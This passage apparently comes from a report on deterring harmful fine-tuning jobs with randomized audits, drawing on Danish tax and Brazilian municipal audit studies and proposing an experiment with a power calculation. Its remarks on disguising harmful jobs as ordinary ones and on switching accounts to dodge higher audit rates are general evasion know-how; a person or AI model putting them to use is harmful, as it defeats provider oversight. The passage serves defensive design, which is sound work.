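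People who had been audited reported more income the following year, and so did people who received a letter. Both effects were statistically significant, and letters that stated a higher audit probability had a larger effect. Because treatments were assigned at random, that difference can't come from more honest people having received the letters stating a higher probability.

This is the closest real test of announcing an audit rate, and the result agrees with the basic inspection game. The letters tested only rates of 50% and 100%, so the result doesn't show how people respond to lower ones. A provider that wants to announce 5% or 10% can't assume it will get a proportional share of the effect.

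The audits and letters affected only income that people reported themselves. Evasion was already close to zero on income that employers and banks reported directly to the tax authority. In fine-tuning, the closest match to self-reported income is a job's stated purpose, so the Danish result suggests that audits would be most useful for checking that purpose.

### Brazilian towns chosen by lottery

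Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money. The lottery picked some municipalities more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare the corruption that auditors found in municipalities with an earlier audit and in those without one.

An audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Avis, Ferraz and Finan fitted a model of politicians' choices to the data and concluded that corruption fell mostly because officials expected more severe consequences other than losing an election, such as legal penalties.

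The 8% measures the effect of having been audited, beyond the effect of knowing that an audit is possible. It doesn't capture the full effect of random audits, because municipalities without an earlier audit also knew that the lottery might pick them, which may have restrained them too. The gain is modest, considering that auditors had examined the accounts in person and prosecutors could act on what they found.

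### How much carries over

A Danish taxpayer files every year under one name, and the tax authority can collect what that person owes. A Brazilian mayor is a public figure whom prosecutors can find. Some fine-tuning customers are in a similar position, such as a company with a signed contract and products that depend on the provider's models. The tax and municipal results should carry over fairly well to such a company if it is tempted to ignore a rule because nobody seems to check.

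These results carry over poorly to an attacker with a stolen or disposable account, because the Brazilian result seems to depend on officials fearing legal penalties. A provider facing such attackers should assume that announcing audit rates deters few of them, and should value its audits mainly for the jobs they stop.

Poachers and fare evaders are closer to fine-tuning attackers, because they are usually unknown to inspectors and can try again the next day. A snare stays in place until someone finds it, much as a harmful model stays on a provider's servers. But the PAWS trials show only that inspectors can learn where to look. Poachers have to set snares where animals go, whereas an attacker can often make a harmful job resemble an ordinary one, so a risk score may become less useful faster in fine-tuning than in poaching patrols.

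No AI company appears to have published a test of randomized audits on its own service. A large provider could run one modeled on the Danish tax experiment. It could tell one random group of customers that it audits at least 10% of their jobs and another that it audits at least 40%. Auditing every job in both groups would make both statements true and allow a fair comparison.

Such a test would need a lot of jobs. Suppose that audits detect 56.2% of harmful jobs, and make two invented assumptions: one job in 1,000 is harmful at the lower announced rate, and human reviewers remove all the false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half in the share of harmful jobs, at the 5% significance level, the provider would need about 84,000 jobs in each group. A service with 100,000 jobs a month would have enough in less than two months. If the fall were only 8%, as in Brazil, it would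 need about 4.2 million jobs in each group, which would take seven years.

Attackers could also distort the comparison by switching groups. Someone who receives the 40% notice might open a second account, be assigned to the 10% group and submit the harmful job there. The provider would then see fewer harmful jobs in one group and more in the other, even if the total had not changed. The provider could limit this switching by assigning verified identities, rather than accounts, to groups, or by giving every customer the same notice and changing the rate between periods. The second approach takes longer because the number of attacks also changes for other reasons, such as the release of a stronger model.
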